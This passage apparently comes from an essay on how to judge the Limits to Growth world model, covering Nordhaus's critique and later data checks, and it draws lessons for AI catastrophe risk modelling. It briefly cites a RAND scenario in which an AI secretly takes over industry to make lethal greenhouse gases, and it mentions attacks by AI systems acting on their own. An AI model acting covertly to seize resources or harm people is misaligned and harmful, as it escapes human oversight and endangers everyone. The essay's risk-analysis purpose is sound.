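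In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in how the world works, industry grows until resources become scarce. Mining then takes more and more capital, so less is left to replace worn-out factories. Industry collapses, and so does farming, because farms depend on fertiliser and fuel. Population keeps growing for a while, then falls as food and medical care run short. In a run with twice the resources, industry grows larger, but pollution causes the collapse instead.

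Meadows and colleagues said that their graphs were "not exact predictions" and showed only how the system tended to behave. They compared this to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without knowing exactly when or where. But they also made the strong prediction that, without major change, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

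They had little evidence for some of the links. For example, they had almost no worldwide data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so they drew several possible curves and tried each in the model. The general pattern of growth and collapse stayed the same, and they kept a curve in which ten times as much pollution has almost no effect but a hundred times as much has a large one. This was a sensible way to deal with one uncertain link, but it couldn't show whether the model had the right links.

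### "Measurement without data"

The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's prototype in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement without data", complaining that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), an essay by the chemist Ugo Bardi, recounts the dispute from the modellers' side. Bardi argues that the modellers did use historical data to set the constants in their equations, but did not print the data beside their graphs.

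The clearest disagreement was about birth rates. Nordhaus compared one equation from the prototype with data on birth rates and national income, and found that the equation didn't match the data. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that he had held food, crowding and pollution constant, although they had varied in the real world. According to Resilience, when they ran the whole model, its birth rates followed the general pattern of the data.

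The modellers were right that one link in a feedback model can't be compared directly with data in which everything else is changing. But their own test was fairly weak, because many different models could produce birth rates that fall as incomes rise. Nordhaus (1992) later conceded, in *Lethal Model 2*, that some equations in *The Limits to Growth* seemed to have been fitted to data, though not estimated statistically.

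His stronger objection was that the model left out continuing technological progress. He made the point with a much simpler growth model, in which fixed land and shrinking resources gradually reduce living standards unless technology improves by at least 0.25% a year. The table applies his figures over a century.

| Technological progress per year | Living standards after 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | 27% lower |
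| 0.2% | 6% lower |
| 0.3% | 6% higher |
| 1% | 2.5 times as high |
| 2% | About 9 times as high |

Technology in developed countries had improved by 1% to 2% a year. The 1972 team had tested its model by changing quantities such as the stock of resources, but Nordhaus argued that these tests did not vary the assumptions that caused the decline. In his simple model without technological progress, doubling the stock of resources raises output by about 9%, but living standards then fall just as fast as before.

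Nordhaus's optimistic result itself assumes that people can fairly easily use labour and machines in place of scarce resources. If nothing could replace a resource, the same arithmetic implies that progress would eventually have to reach about 1.5% a year to prevent decline. That is in the middle of the historical range, so growth would be far less certain. Nordhaus accepted that the question was empirical and that critics would have been wrong to call the pessimistic scenario impossible.

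He also showed that even a simple model can be hard to predict. His three short equations for output, births and labour produced steady growth, regular cycles or chaotic swings, depending on the values he chose. Small changes separated the regular cycles from the chaotic swings. He raised one value from 3.5 to 4.0 and another from 3.5 to 4.1.

### What fifty years of data settled

Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that the 1972 *Limits to Growth* team never predicted collapse by 2000, a prediction that would have been easy to check. He compared the team's scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000, and the data best matched a scenario that ends in collapse.

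Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios. The data were close to all four, but closest to one in which the world has twice the original supply of resources and eventually collapses, and another in which technology improves quickly and the decline is moderate. These two scenarios differ mainly after 2020, so the data couldn't distinguish between them. According to her summary for the Club of Rome, which commissioned the 1972 study, the standard run was no longer the closest match.

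The close match with history supports the prediction of collapse less than it seems to. All the scenarios describe a growing world economy up to about 2020, so simply assuming that growth would continue could have matched much of the same data. The data can't yet test what the scenarios predict will happen after growth stops, which is what people most want to know.

The model's dates have done worse. By Nordhaus's account, the main scenario in the modellers' 1992 update had food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40% over the next three decades. Instead, it kept rising. The modellers could reply that they never meant the dates to be exact, but a prediction is very hard to refute if its date can always move. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) adjusted a later version of the model to fit recent data and still found a collapse, with higher peaks that came a few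 years later. Adjusting the model's numbers doesn't test the links between them, but it did produce a prediction that people can check fairly soon, because the decline begins in the decade after the paper.

Four years into the debate, Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* called the claim of imminent physical limits "unproven and unprovable". "Unprovable" was too strong, since a collapse would be obvious. But data were unlikely to settle the argument, because the two sides also disagreed about theories, principles and values, as *The World Model Controversy* (2005) explains.

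### What modellers can still check

Modellers can vary one uncertain input at a time and see how much the result changes. If the result barely changes, an error in that input matters less, and they can spend their time on the others. If it changes a lot, they should publish the range instead of a single figure. They can also check whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. But as Nordhaus's criticism shows, these tests don't reveal whether the model has left something out.

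Comparing models with different structures is a better way to find a missing factor. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, and note that disagreements among them can reveal which assumptions matter most. Nordhaus's model disagreed with the world model because Nordhaus included technological progress and easier substitution, so researchers could tell from the disagreement what to measure.

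Agreement between models is useful only if they could have produced different results. The 1992 update reported that overshoot and collapse had been by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. But those runs used largely the same structure, so together they were closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands. AI risk models could have the same problem if they all rely on the same benchmarks or the same AI-simulated experts.

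Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, which they can do because they can check their forecasts every day. Modellers of AI catastrophes have no such record, so for now they would have to weight their models largely by judgement.

Models with very different estimates of total harm can still rank the same intervention first. In an invented example, one model estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks at $20 million a year and the other at $300 million.

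| Intervention | Harm prevented per year, first model | Harm prevented per year, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster repair of software flaws | $8 million | $105 million |
| Staff training | $4 million | $60 million |
| Better backups | $2 million | $30 million |

If the three cost the same, faster repair is the best choice in both models, whichever total is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. But it doesn't settle whether to spend the money at all. At $50 million a year, faster repair would be well worth the money under the second model but not under the first.

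Researchers can also test parts of a model. If a model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of growing cells, a randomised trial can show whether that is roughly right. Randomised trials are particularly useful because they avoid the problem in the birth-rate dispute, since the two groups differ only in whether they have AI, apart from chance. Researchers can also use past attacks to check estimates of how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, although sources often disagree about the damage.

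Even checking against ordinary statistics can reveal a large error. According to the 1992 update, a world with industrial output of $350 per person could be as comfortable as Europe was in 1990. Nordhaus calculated that this figure was too low by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows, one of the modellers, told him that it referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that it was still too low by a factor of 11.

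None of these checks can establish that a model gives the right probability of a catastrophe. How good a model needs to be depends on its purpose. A rough model may be enough to choose between two defences, but a company that claims its AI system is safe needs a trustworthy upper limit on the risk, which is much harder to provide.

### Do precise figures do more harm than good?

Some sceptics think that numbers make speculation look like science. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing critics of environmental predictions of doom, who claim no special knowledge of AI, urge readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. They accept that AI brings real risks, but expect these to resemble old risks more than most people admit.

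Their main example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, of whether AI could cause human extinction. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to kill everyone. They ask why an AI system that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. RAND might have a good answer, such as that gases are easier to make unnoticed. But the two scenarios may rest on different assumptions about what AI could do in secret, and a reader who saw only a percentage for each couldn't tell.

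The usual reply is that people who reject formal models still rely on informal ones. Meadows and colleagues argued this in 1972, before Nordhaus's attack, writing that decisions can't wait for perfect models and that people will base them on some model anyway, "mental or written". An official who decides not to regulate AI because a catastrophe sounds far-fetched has in effect given it a low probability. The expectation in Breakthrough Journal that new risks will resemble old ones is also a model, and needs evidence too.

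Nordhaus's criticism supports this reply. He could identify the missing technological progress because the 1972 team had written its assumptions down, and he praised its careful documentation of the model. But he found no description of the 1992 update's equations in the published work and had to extract them from a computer program the modellers gave him.

AI risk models are harder to publish in full because a detailed account of how an attack could succeed might help someone carry it out. The workshop participants suggested publishing the general findings and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. AI developers have commercial reasons to prefer low risk estimates, so Jackson and colleagues want independent organisations to check the models. They also say that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it.

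The reply strongly supports writing assumptions down, but it gives much less support to publishing a single probability of catastrophe, because people tend to repeat such a figure without the assumptions behind it. It would be more honest to report that faster repair did best in four different models, that their totals ranged from $20 million to $300 million a year, and that none of them included attacks by AI systems acting on their own. Sceptics could then dispute a particular assumption, and officials would still know which defence to consider first.
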